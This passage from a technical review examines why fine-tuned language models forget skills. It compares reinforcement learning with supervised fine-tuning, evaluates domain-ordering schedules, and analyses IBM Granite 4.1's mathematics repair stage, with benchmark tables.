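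The same result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the KL explanation. By the formula above, the starting model's own correct answers are samples from the closest perfect policy, so they should be ideal SFT data. The equivalent data worked better than reinforcement learning in the digit task, but training language models on their own correct answers caused severe forgetting.

A likely reason is that the researchers sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on them twice. A few samples can represent a choice among ten digits fairly well, but not the huge number of ways to write a correct answer. The model may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. The KL was far higher than with GRPO in every case, which supports this explanation. The result doesn't refute the link between KL and forgetting, but it shows that starting with nearby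 answers isn't enough to keep the model close.

Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass, a method called Iterative-SFT, was enough to remove most of the forgetting. Models trained this way learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary SFT, or better. Iterative-SFT takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which generates answers at every step. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

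The best-supported explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning is that it trains on fresh answers from the model itself. These answers probably help partly through their effect on the KL shift. Negative examples and the KL penalty seem less important.

### A skill that RLVR lost

Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting, even when it causes less than SFT. Phan and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual reasoning problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. Its score on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a question refers to, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Their plot of this kind of skill during training shows the model falling below its starting level after about 100 iterations.

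Scores improved on seven of the nine benchmarks, and the only fall besides the one on LISA was about one point, in reading text in images. An average over all nine would have shown a sizeable gain and hidden the loss on LISA. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. both measured forgetting as an average over several tests, so their low figures could hide similar losses.

Phan and colleagues also tested reasoning models that other developers had released, and many were worse at perception than their base models. This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, because those developers used different and often complicated training pipelines. One model, Vision-R1-7B, scored zero on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams. Random guessing would do better, so the model probably gave its answers in a format that the grading program couldn't read.

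The researchers' remedy, RECAP, combines replay with changing weights for the different training objectives. They mix the reasoning problems with other data, such as tasks on locating objects and reading text. For each objective $k$, RECAP compares the average loss over the latest window of steps, $\mu_k$, with the average over the previous window, $\tilde\mu_k$. It also measures how much the loss varied over both windows, $\sigma_k$. The weight is

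$$\lambda_k=\frac{K e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ is 5 by default. Objectives get more weight if their loss is falling or unstable. The reward for using the right answer format, for example, soon levels off and loses weight.

The next table shows results on LISA and two reasoning tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse. The last column gives results on OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images.

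| Training | LISA | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse | OCRBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 38.6 |
| Equal replay | 65.2 | 31.9 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| Equal replay with a KL penalty | 65.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 34.2 | 40.8 | 39.7 |

Simple replay with equal weights prevented the loss on LISA but reduced the gain in reasoning. Adding a KL penalty to replay reduced that gain further and did not improve LISA results any more, though it helped with reading text. RECAP kept both the old skill and the new ones.

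However, the changing weights seem unlikely to make such a large difference. Late in training, $s$ is about 1.0 for the format objective and about 1.3 for the reasoning objective, so with $T$ at 5, reasoning gets only about 6% more weight than format. The weights can differ more at the start, when some losses fall quickly. Repeated runs would show how much of RECAP's advantage over equal replay is due to chance.

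The replayed data included object location, which is closely related to what LISA measures, so LISA was an easy case for replay. Equal replay didn't protect text reading, although the mix included text-reading data too.

### Counting forgetting question by question

An average score can hide losses within a single benchmark as well as between benchmarks. A model that forgets 12 facts and learns 12 others gets the same score as before, but a user who needs one of the forgotten facts is worse off. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers to each question before and after training, and defines forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong.

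On multiple-choice tests, some of those changes are only lucky guesses that didn't happen again. If a model with accuracy $a_{\text{before}}$ either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, the expected share of such changes is

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but its answers change from right to wrong on 12% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 12%. Chance accounts for 3 points of the right-to-wrong changes, so the model really forgot the answers to 9% of the questions, although its overall score hasn't changed.

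This correction doesn't account for all the randomness, because the models sample their answers. A question that a model gets right half the time will go from right to wrong in a quarter of comparisons, even if the model hasn't changed. The researchers recommend repeating the tests with several random seeds, which makes the estimates steadier but doesn't remove these switches from right to wrong.

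Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of released models on 12 benchmarks. They call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high if it is over 20%. Most training caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training a base model to reason caused about as much forgetting as ordinary instruction tuning, but brought larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less.

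The researchers report results for SFT and reinforcement learning together because the two behaved similarly. This similarity appears to contradict the 2025 experiments, but the released models differ in their data, starting points and amount of training, so the study can't isolate the effect of the training method. Intellect-2, which was trained with reinforcement learning, forgot very little and gained very little, probably because its training barely changed it.

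Much of the measured forgetting was a change in answer format. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, and others answered a multiple-choice question with a number when it asked for a letter. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, found that SFT changed more than the format. They compared each trained model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the representations are arranged identically. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

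Harmon and colleagues also tested weight averaging, the best remedy in the earlier comparison on OpenLLaMA. Mixing the trained model's weights with those of its starting checkpoint did not reliably reduce forgetting, and for two of the three models, even a small share of the old weights worsened performance. The researchers suggest that these models had moved too far from their starting points for averaging to work. Averaging may therefore work better after a short preference stage than after long training on reasoning.

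### When the unrewarded answers are good ones

*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a case in which negative examples did cause forgetting. The study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to recommend products by reading the codes of items a user has chosen before and generating the code of the next one. The model first learned from past choices through SFT, then trained with GRPO and a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

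For each user, GRPO sampled 16 candidate items and rewarded the one the user had chosen, if it was among them. The table shows how training changed the percentage of test users whose next item appeared in the model's top 5, 10, 100 or 500 recommendations.

| Dataset | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | +0.71 | +0.44 | −2.77 | −5.14 |
| Industrial | +0.54 | +0.51 | −1.27 | −1.51 |
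| Beauty | +0.28 | +0.47 | −0.31 | −0.49 |
| Toys | +0.30 | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Sports | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.67 |

The first few recommendations improved on all five datasets, but the longer lists got worse. These losses are consistent in direction, though small except on Office. The longer lists matter because many companies pass hundreds of recommendations to a second system that makes the final choice. Developers usually report only the top ten, where four of the five datasets show a gain.

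This happens because the data record only one next choice per user. GRPO treats the other candidates as wrong, even though they are the model's best guesses and often what similar users choose next. If a printer buyer's next purchase was paper, GRPO makes ink less likely for that buyer and, because the weights are shared, for other printer buyers too. When a user does want ink, the model may not include it among the 16 samples, and then no reward raises its probability again.

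To test this, the researchers removed the negative advantages from the updates, which eliminated both the decline in performance and the gain at the top of the list. Keeping only the negative advantages made the decline at least three times larger. Users whose next items had received the most penalties also had the largest declines.

The remedy adds a term that preserves the SFT model's ordering of items outside the 16 samples. On the Office dataset, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost from the top 500 and kept the gain at the top. On the other datasets, it restored the top 500 to about the SFT level. Like a KL penalty, the term compares the model with an earlier version, but it covers items that the current model did not sample.

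This is consistent with the four-way test on chemistry, where an answer that scored zero was wrong, so making it less likely did little harm. But in the recommender, many answers that score zero are good ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues also prove that the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would not lower the expected share of correct items in a list of any length. The damage comes from estimating the update with a few samples and a single recorded choice.

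### Why a learned reward may behave differently

The main gap in this evidence is that most of it comes from experiments with verifiable rewards. The three 2025 comparisons rewarded correct answers or completed tasks, Phan and colleagues used answers that a program could check, and the recommender experiment used recorded choices. None of these experiments trained a model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. Harmon and colleagues included released chat models but compared them with their base models, so the results can't separate the effects of a preference stage from those of SFT.

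With a reward of 1 or 0, many policies can be equally good, and on-policy training can settle on one near the starting point. A reward model, however, gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so without a KL penalty the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely it was at the start. A starting model that answers correctly 80% of the time can reach a perfect score on a verifiable reward with a KL divergence from its starting point of only 0.22 nats. Reaching the best possible reward-model score takes 6.9 nats if the starting model gives the highest-scoring answer once in a thousand attempts.

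Training on learned rewards also has no natural stopping point. Under RLVR, a prompt causes no more updates once every sampled answer is correct. Reward-model scores rarely tie, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so small differences still produce full-sized updates. If four good answers score 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.2, the lowest gets an advantage of −1.41 and becomes less likely. GRPO also penalised good answers in the recommender, but none of these studies tested whether this causes similar losses in chat models.

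The direct evidence on preference rewards is less encouraging than the RLVR results. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and translation despite on-policy training with a KL penalty, and the chat stage in the Qwen3 experiments lowered mathematics scores even with the best penalty. On-policy training probably helped in these cases too, since SFT on the same preferences might have done more damage. But developers can't assume that RLHF will preserve mathematical ability just because RLVR preserved other skills.

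## Experiments on the order and mixing of training domains

A developer who wants a model to be good at both mathematics and chat has to decide when to train it on each. A training schedule sets the order of the domains, their shares of each batch, the length of each stage, and whether a domain is repeated later.

Interleaving means training on one domain for a short block of steps, switching to the next, and cycling through the domains many times. The table compares interleaved, sequential and joint schedules for 600 steps of training on mathematics, code and chat, with 120 prompts per batch.

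| Schedule | Training | Longest gap without mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 200 steps of mathematics, then 200 of code, then 200 of chat | 400 steps |
| Interleaved | 10 steps of mathematics, 10 of code and 10 of chat, repeated 20 times | 20 steps |
| Joint | 40 prompts from each domain in every batch | None |

All three schedules use 24,000 mathematics prompts. They differ in how long other training can damage the model's mathematical ability before it practises mathematics again. If each block were a single step, interleaving would be almost the same as a joint stage, except that each domain would get its own update instead of sharing a combined one.

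### Early evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, used SFT to test how task order affects forgetting. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The safety tasks included spotting toxic statements and answering questions without relying on stereotypes. The capability tasks were questions about science or common sense. In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 points on safety tasks and 3.8 on capability tasks.

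Their explanation depends on how sharply the first task's loss rises when the weights change. If the first stage ends at a minimum of its loss and the second stage then moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the first loss rises by at most about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where $\rho$ is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. The first task determines $\rho$, and the second determines how far the weights move. Two of the three safety tasks ended at much sharper minima than the capability tasks, which would explain why the model forgot them more. The formula also gives a reason for using a small learning rate in the second stage, since halving the distance cuts the maximum damage to a quarter. Higher second-stage learning rates did cause more forgetting in the experiments.

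### Mathematics, science and logic in every order

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B-Base on three domains in every possible order, with 5,000 problems from each domain. The science test was GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie.

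| Schedule | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Joint | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics, logic, science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Mathematics, science, logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic, science, mathematics | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
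| Science, logic, mathematics | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

(The paper gives the best order an average of 70.0, but its three scores average 69.3.)

The joint stage had a higher average than any of the six orders, and the best order beat the worst by 13 points. The three orders with mathematics before science did better on both subjects than the three with science before mathematics. Six more orders, with puzzles in place of logic, showed the same pattern. Across all 12 orders, final science scores were between 35.9% and 39.4% when mathematics came before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% when it came after. The results appear to come from one run per order, so this consistency is reassuring.

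Forgetting explains part of the pattern. When the researchers trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. But forgetting can't explain the low logic score from the worst order, which ended with logic. That model scored 24 points lower on logic than one trained on logic alone, so its earlier training must have made it worse at learning logic. Mathematics scores were also higher when mathematics came before science than when it came after. In these experiments, putting the most important domain last to protect it from forgetting would have been a poor choice.

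The domains also differ in how much they help each other. In single-domain runs, training on science, logic or puzzles raised mathematics scores by 18 to 24 points, compared with 26 points from training on mathematics itself. Logic scores rose from 21% to 98% after logic training, but were 33% or lower after training on any other domain. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base was pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, so any reinforcement learning can bring out its mathematical ability. They don't have a tested explanation for the effect of order.

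### Predicting a good order

Four domains have 24 possible orders, too many for most developers to try. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predict the results of each order from one training run per domain. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, code, general questions and creative writing, without a KL penalty. The first three domains had checkable rewards, and another language model judged the writing.

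For each pair of domains, they measure backward transfer, the effect of training on domain $i$ on accuracy in domain $j$:

$$B_{ij}=\log\frac{\text{accuracy on } j \text{ after training on } i}{\text{accuracy on } j \text{ before}}$$

They then assume that training on a domain always brings it to the same accuracy, and that each later stage multiplies that accuracy by a fixed factor, $e^{B_{ij}}$. For example, training on general questions alone lowered the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, a factor of 0.85. Training on writing alone raised it to 78.3. The predicted writing score after training on writing and then on general questions is therefore about 66. A good order starts with the domains that lower other scores the most, before training has raised those scores.

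The researchers chose code, mathematics, general questions and then writing.

| Training | Mathematics | General questions | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| A separate model for each domain | 56.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| Merging the four separate models' weights | 54.8 | 49.8 | 34.4 | 67.5 |
| Joint | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| Sequential, in the chosen order | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

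The sequential model's average was 3.4 points (6.2%) higher than the joint model's. Li and colleagues also trained models in less promising orders. A model trained on general questions first scored 39.0% on them at the end, close to the predicted 38.8% and far below the 52.2% from the chosen order. The prediction for code was less accurate, with 36.7% predicted and 31.6% measured.

The evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence that this sequence beats joint training. More than half of the sequential model's advantage in mathematics comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The paper's standard deviations are small, about 0.3 points for mathematics and code and 2 points for writing, but they probably reflect variation between repeated tests more than variation between training runs.

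The researchers also used test scores to help choose the order, which favours the sequential model. The order their formula ranked highest was mathematics, code, general questions, then writing when they used the test data, and code, writing, mathematics, then general questions when they used separate validation data. The order they chose came second in both rankings.

### Chat before or after mathematics

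Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, ran the comparison closest to the problem of preserving mathematical ability during RLHF. They used a reward model to score chat responses and rewarded mathematics responses for correct answers. Every schedule had the same amount of training, two passes through each domain's data. The chat score is the average of three benchmarks, one of which can give negative scores.

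| Model | Schedule | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Joint | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Joint, with gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Joint | 34.1 | 23.4 |
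| Llama-3.1-8B | Joint, with gradient surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 |

A Qwen model trained only on mathematics scored about 61.7 in mathematics, so the chat stage lowered the mathematics score by less than two points. Mathematics training after chat did more damage, lowering the chat score by about seven points. Training on mathematics first also made the model less able to learn chat, and its final chat score was almost ten points below that of a chat-only model.

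Cai and colleagues explain this with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model trained on mathematics first produces less varied answers in the chat stage, while one trained on chat first explores more in the mathematics stage. They therefore recommend training on chat first.

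Li and colleagues saw the same changes in entropy but recommend the opposite order, with creative writing last. When they made sampling more random while training on general questions, accuracy on those questions fell from 51.4% to 13.9%, so they advise against raising entropy before a stage that needs precise answers. The Llama results above also count against putting chat first, since mathematics training wiped out that model's chat score. Entropy doesn't yet seem a reliable guide to choosing an order.

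Gradient surgery tries to remove the conflict between the mathematics and chat gradients within a joint stage. It uses the same kind of projection as Sun and colleagues' method, but only when they conflict, and it removes the conflicting part from both gradients before adding them. Cai and colleagues apply it separately to each component of the network, because a conflict in one layer is no reason to change the update in another.

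Almost nine-tenths of the improvement in Qwen's average chat score came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The other two chat benchmarks rose by only 1.2 and 3.5 points. On Llama, the method raised the chat score by 9.4 points but slightly lowered the mathematics score.

### Joint training compared with specialists

Joint training looks better when every reward is verifiable. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares training jointly on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use with training on each domain separately. All the models start from the same version of Qwen3-4B-Base, after SFT on 14 million examples. The researchers trained a specialist in each domain for 400 steps, then combined the five through on-policy distillation, in which the specialists score the tokens of a single student model's answers. They trained the joint model for 1,000 steps.

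The two approaches scored almost the same on average across nine benchmarks, with 61.2 for the joint model and 61.6 for the combined specialists. The joint model needed only 58% as many GPU hours. It also beat the mathematics specialist on AIME 2024, by 81.2% to 77.7%, though it was nearly two points behind the code specialist on one version of LiveCodeBench. When the researchers cut each specialist's training to 200 steps, so that both approaches used the same total number of steps, the joint model led by 4.15 points on average.

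*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports more interference in a mixture that includes chat. Qwen3-4B models trained jointly on four domains did clearly worse than single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. Together with the results of Cai and colleagues, this suggests that chat is harder to combine with other domains than code or science. However, the studies also differ in their data and starting models, so the comparison isn't controlled.

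Developers may choose a schedule for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In a joint stage, the whole batch has to wait for the slowest answers. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that checking 1,024 answers took about 4 seconds for mathematics and about 552 seconds for programs. NVIDIA therefore trained the two domains separately. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA put science questions, tool use and structured output in one joint stage, partly because their answers took similar times to write and check. It also saw no benchmark scores fall. DeepSeek and Qwen have trained production models on many domains jointly.

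### Returning to mathematics after code

The AceReason-Nemotron models were trained on mathematics, then code, then mathematics again. The developers started from models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers and used a KL coefficient of zero. They raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens in the first mathematics stage and to 32,000 during the code stage, then kept it there for the final mathematics stage.

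| Model | Point in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Start | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| 7B | After mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 |
| 7B | After code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 7B | Final model | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| 14B | Start | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 14B | After mathematics | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| 14B | After code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
| 14B | Final model | 78.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |

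Code training did almost no harm to mathematics performance. AIME scores changed by no more than one point during the code stage, and each score is an average over 64 runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from sampling. The return to mathematics therefore continued the earlier mathematics training, with a higher length limit, rather than repairing damage, and it added two to three and a half points.

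It is less clear whether the final mathematics stage reduced the models' coding ability. The coding scores reported before and after that stage are identical to the decimal for both model sizes on two versions of LiveCodeBench. Four exact matches would be surprising after more training, so the developers may have reused the earlier scores. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes the three-part schedule as "slightly more effective and efficient" than finishing all the mathematics training before starting on code, but gives no figures for that comparison.

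*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same order as the previous version with a stronger 7B starting model, and tested it in more detail. In one experiment, training continued on mathematics alone up to the 32,000-token limit, and the model scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 63.5% on AIME 2025. The model trained on the full schedule, with code in the middle, scored 72.6% and 64.8%. It scored 57.2% on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 53.5% for the mathematics-only model. The code stages improved coding with no apparent loss in mathematics performance.

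Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the first mathematics stage, which limited answers to 8,000 tokens. That stage lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%, but models that went through it reached 56.7% after the next stage, compared with 51.8% for models that skipped it. The researchers think the limit taught the model to reason more concisely, which helped once it was allowed longer answers. Extending the first stage from 1,200 steps to 1,600 or 2,300 brought no consistent benefit later.

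### A repair stage in the wrong subject

A final training stage can restore a lost ability if it trains that ability or a closely related one. IBM used mathematics training to restore the mathematical ability that Granite 4.1 had lost. In *TÜDÜM* (Bingöl and Türkoğlu, 2026), the repair stage covered mathematics, but the biggest loss was in instruction following.

The researchers wanted Qwen3.5-27B to write its reasoning in Turkish. They first used SFT with LoRA to train it on 15,991 Turkish examples, about 60% of them mathematics and 32% science. This made its reasoning more consistently Turkish but lowered its IFEval score from 88.6% to 72.9%. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,339 Turkish mathematics problems, using a KL coefficient of 0.01 and extra rewards for correct formatting and for using Turkish.

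| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After 50 steps of mathematics RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| HumanEval | 89.4 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| GPQA | 73.1 | 71.6 | 67.8 |
| IFEval | 88.6 | 72.9 | 74.9 |

Bingöl and Türkoğlu chose the 50-step checkpoint because it had the best overall average. Of the six checkpoints, the one at 100 steps had the highest IFEval score, 75.7%, which recovers less than a fifth of the loss. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so this small recovery could be partly chance. With longer training, the score had fallen to 74.0% after 300 steps.

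Mathematics and coding scores mostly recovered, but the science score fell further. The researchers acknowledge that the extra reward for Turkish may also have competed with instruction following, and they recommend adding instruction-following tasks to the reinforcement learning stage.

### Alternating SFT and reinforcement learning

A schedule can also interleave training methods within a single domain. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics separately with reinforcement learning and with SFT, and tracked its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the model could already answer often, while SFT did better on those it had failed in all eight attempts. SFT also made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly.

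ReLIFT uses SFT only on the hardest questions. The model trains mainly with GRPO. When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the model can't learn from that question with GRPO, so ReLIFT stores it with a correct solution from a stronger model. Once the stored questions fill a batch, the model takes one SFT step on them and goes back to GRPO. SFT steps are frequent at first and become rarer as the model improves.

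ReLIFT averaged 52.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, and Ma and colleagues report that it beat SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. One version of the last baseline used 8,640 written solutions, the same number as ReLIFT. But those solutions came from the general training set, whereas ReLIFT's were for questions the model had just failed. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of alternating the two methods from the benefit of choosing harder questions for SFT.

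A paper from April 2026 found that researchers had compared methods of this kind with faulty baselines. Until someone repeats the comparison with a correct version of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, developers have little reason to prefer the more complicated schedule.

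## How IBM's Granite 4.1 lost and regained mathematics

IBM trained Granite 4.1 with a joint stage, a cautious RLHF stage and a final stage to repair mathematics. It used the same schedule for the models with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. IBM gives the main settings for every stage, but in the text it reports score changes at only two points, after RLHF and at the end.

### The four stages

IBM first fine-tuned each base model for three passes over about 4.1 million examples. A language model had screened the examples and rejected any with a wrong calculation, even if they were otherwise good. The learning rate peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the highest rate used in the reinforcement learning that followed.

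During reinforcement learning, each model generated 16 answers to every prompt. IBM updated the models using GRPO with a modified loss from the DAPO method, which it considers more stable.

| Stage | Training prompts | Number of prompts | Learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Nine domains, including mathematics and chat | 45,504 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| RLHF | General chat | 17,920 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 |
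| Identity and knowledge calibration | Questions about the model itself and the limits of its knowledge | 1,728 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics only | 13,504 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |

The prompt counts for the joint, RLHF and mathematics stages are averages over the three models.

IBM used a joint stage so that every update would reflect all the domains at once. It says this prevents catastrophic forgetting and keeps regressions on individual tasks small. The other seven domains were science, logic, instruction following, structured output, database queries, reasoning about time, and learning from examples in the prompt. IBM chose the learning rate and β that performed best for this mixture.

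IBM intended the RLHF stage to make the models more helpful and better at conversation. A multilingual reward model scored the answers. For this stage, IBM lowered the learning rate and raised β, the weight of the KL penalty, to limit drift from what the models had already learned. It kept those settings for the identity stage, which took about 40 steps and made the models much better at identifying themselves.

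IBM says the mathematics stage lets the models recover from the drop that RLHF caused. For this stage, IBM returned to the joint stage's learning rate and β, but gave no separate reason for doing so.

IBM says it experimented extensively with different recipes and found that this sequence of stages minimized forgetting and gave the best performance across domains. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* adds that giving each stage its own target helps avoid the trade-offs of training everything in a single stage. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's claim that the joint stage, which used 58% of all the prompts, prevented forgetting. The trade-off between chat and mathematics appeared in RLHF, a stage with a single target.

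### How long each stage was

IBM gives the number of steps only for the identity stage, but the others can be estimated. The batch size was 1,024 and all four prompt counts are multiples of 64, so each batch probably held 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. If so, one pass through the prompts took about 711 steps in the joint stage, 280 in RLHF and 211 in mathematics. The identity stage's 40 steps would be about one and a half passes.

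The mathematics stage may have trained the model less than its step count suggests. DAPO normally replaces any prompt whose answers all earn the same reward, because identical rewards give GRPO no training signal. IBM turned this feature off because it takes too much computation. If a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem, all 16 answers will be right 44% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to training. At a 99% chance, this happens 85% of the time. Chat prompts are scored by a reward model, whose scores rarely tie, so almost every chat prompt would have produced an update. IBM doesn't say how difficult its mathematics prompts were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

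### The drop and the recovery

RLHF raised the models' AlpacaEval scores by an average of about 18.9 points over SFT, but it lowered their mathematics scores. IBM names GSM8K and DeepMind-Math as examples. By the end of the mathematics stage, the models exceeded their SFT scores by an average of about 3.8 points on GSM8K and 23.48 points on DeepMind-Math.

The claim that RLHF caused the drop is reasonable. If IBM tested the models just before and just after the stage, nothing else had changed. But that comparison can't show which part of RLHF was responsible. The reward model might have favoured answers with less working, or the models might have started presenting their results in a format the grading program couldn't read.

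The three released models average 91.2% on GSM8K and 75.5% on DeepMind-Math. Subtracting IBM's gains gives averages of about 87.4% and 52.1% after SFT, assuming IBM tested the SFT and final models the same way. The gain on DeepMind-Math is about six times as large in percentage points, partly because there was more room to improve. The later training removed about 30% of the errors on GSM8K and about half of those on DeepMind-Math.

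IBM put eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, which show the model how to set out its answer, but none before the DeepMind-Math questions. A drop in the DeepMind-Math score could therefore come largely from a change in answer format, as could part of the later gain, but a drop on GSM8K is harder to explain that way. The size of each drop would help distinguish a formatting problem from a loss of ability, but it isn't in IBM's text.

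A training curve for the mathematics stage would help too, since a jump in scores within the first 20 steps would suggest that RLHF had only hidden the ability.

### Why a gain over SFT says little about the repair

IBM measures the final mathematics scores against the SFT models, but two of the stages in between trained mathematics. The overall gain is the sum of four changes:

$$G = J - D + I + M$$

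Here $J$ is the gain from the joint stage, $D$ the drop in RLHF, $I$ any change in the identity stage and $M$ the gain from the mathematics stage. For DeepMind-Math, $G$ is 23.48, but IBM's text doesn't give the other four values. The next table shows three hypothetical training histories that all end 23.5 points above SFT, with no change in the identity stage.

| | History A | History B | History C |
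|---|---|---|---|
| Joint stage | +5 | +20 | +30 |
| RLHF | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| Mathematics stage | +28.5 | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| Final score compared with SFT | +23.5 | +23.5 | +23.5 |
| Final score compared with the model before RLHF | +18.5 | +3.5 | −6.5 |

In history A, the mathematics stage does far more than repair the damage, but in history C the final model is still worse at mathematics than it was before RLHF. IBM's statement that the models "recover from this drop" is evidence against history C, but the published gains are compatible with it. A developer deciding whether to copy the schedule needs to know the last row of the table, which a comparison with SFT can't provide.

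Some of the 18.9 points gained on AlpacaEval may also have come from the joint stage, which included general chat, rather than from RLHF. Without separate figures for the two stages, nobody can calculate how many points the models lost in mathematics for each point they gained in chat during RLHF.

It is also unclear how much of the chat gain remained after the mathematics stage. The released models score 38.6%, 50.1% and 56.2% on AlpacaEval, from smallest to largest, so they avoided the near-total loss that Cai and colleagues saw in Llama. But IBM reports the 18.9-point gain from RLHF and gives no later comparison, so the mathematics stage could have lowered the scores by several points without the published figures showing it.

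IBM put three sizes of model through the same schedule, but averaging over them also hides any differences by size. Its unpublished scores could show whether small models still lose more from RLHF than large ones, as Bai and colleagues found. The drop might have been severe at 3 billion parameters and negligible at 30 billion, in which case the largest model hardly needed a repair stage.

### The drop despite cautious settings

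IBM took both standard precautions in the RLHF stage, and the stage was short, but mathematics scores still fell. If IBM used Adam and each stage made one pass through its prompts, RLHF could have changed any single weight by at most about 0.00008. Under the same assumptions, the limit for the joint stage, which did not damage mathematics, was about 0.00036, over four times as high.

This makes sense because the joint stage kept rewarding correct mathematics while the weights changed, whereas RLHF applied neither its reward nor its KL penalty to mathematics prompts.

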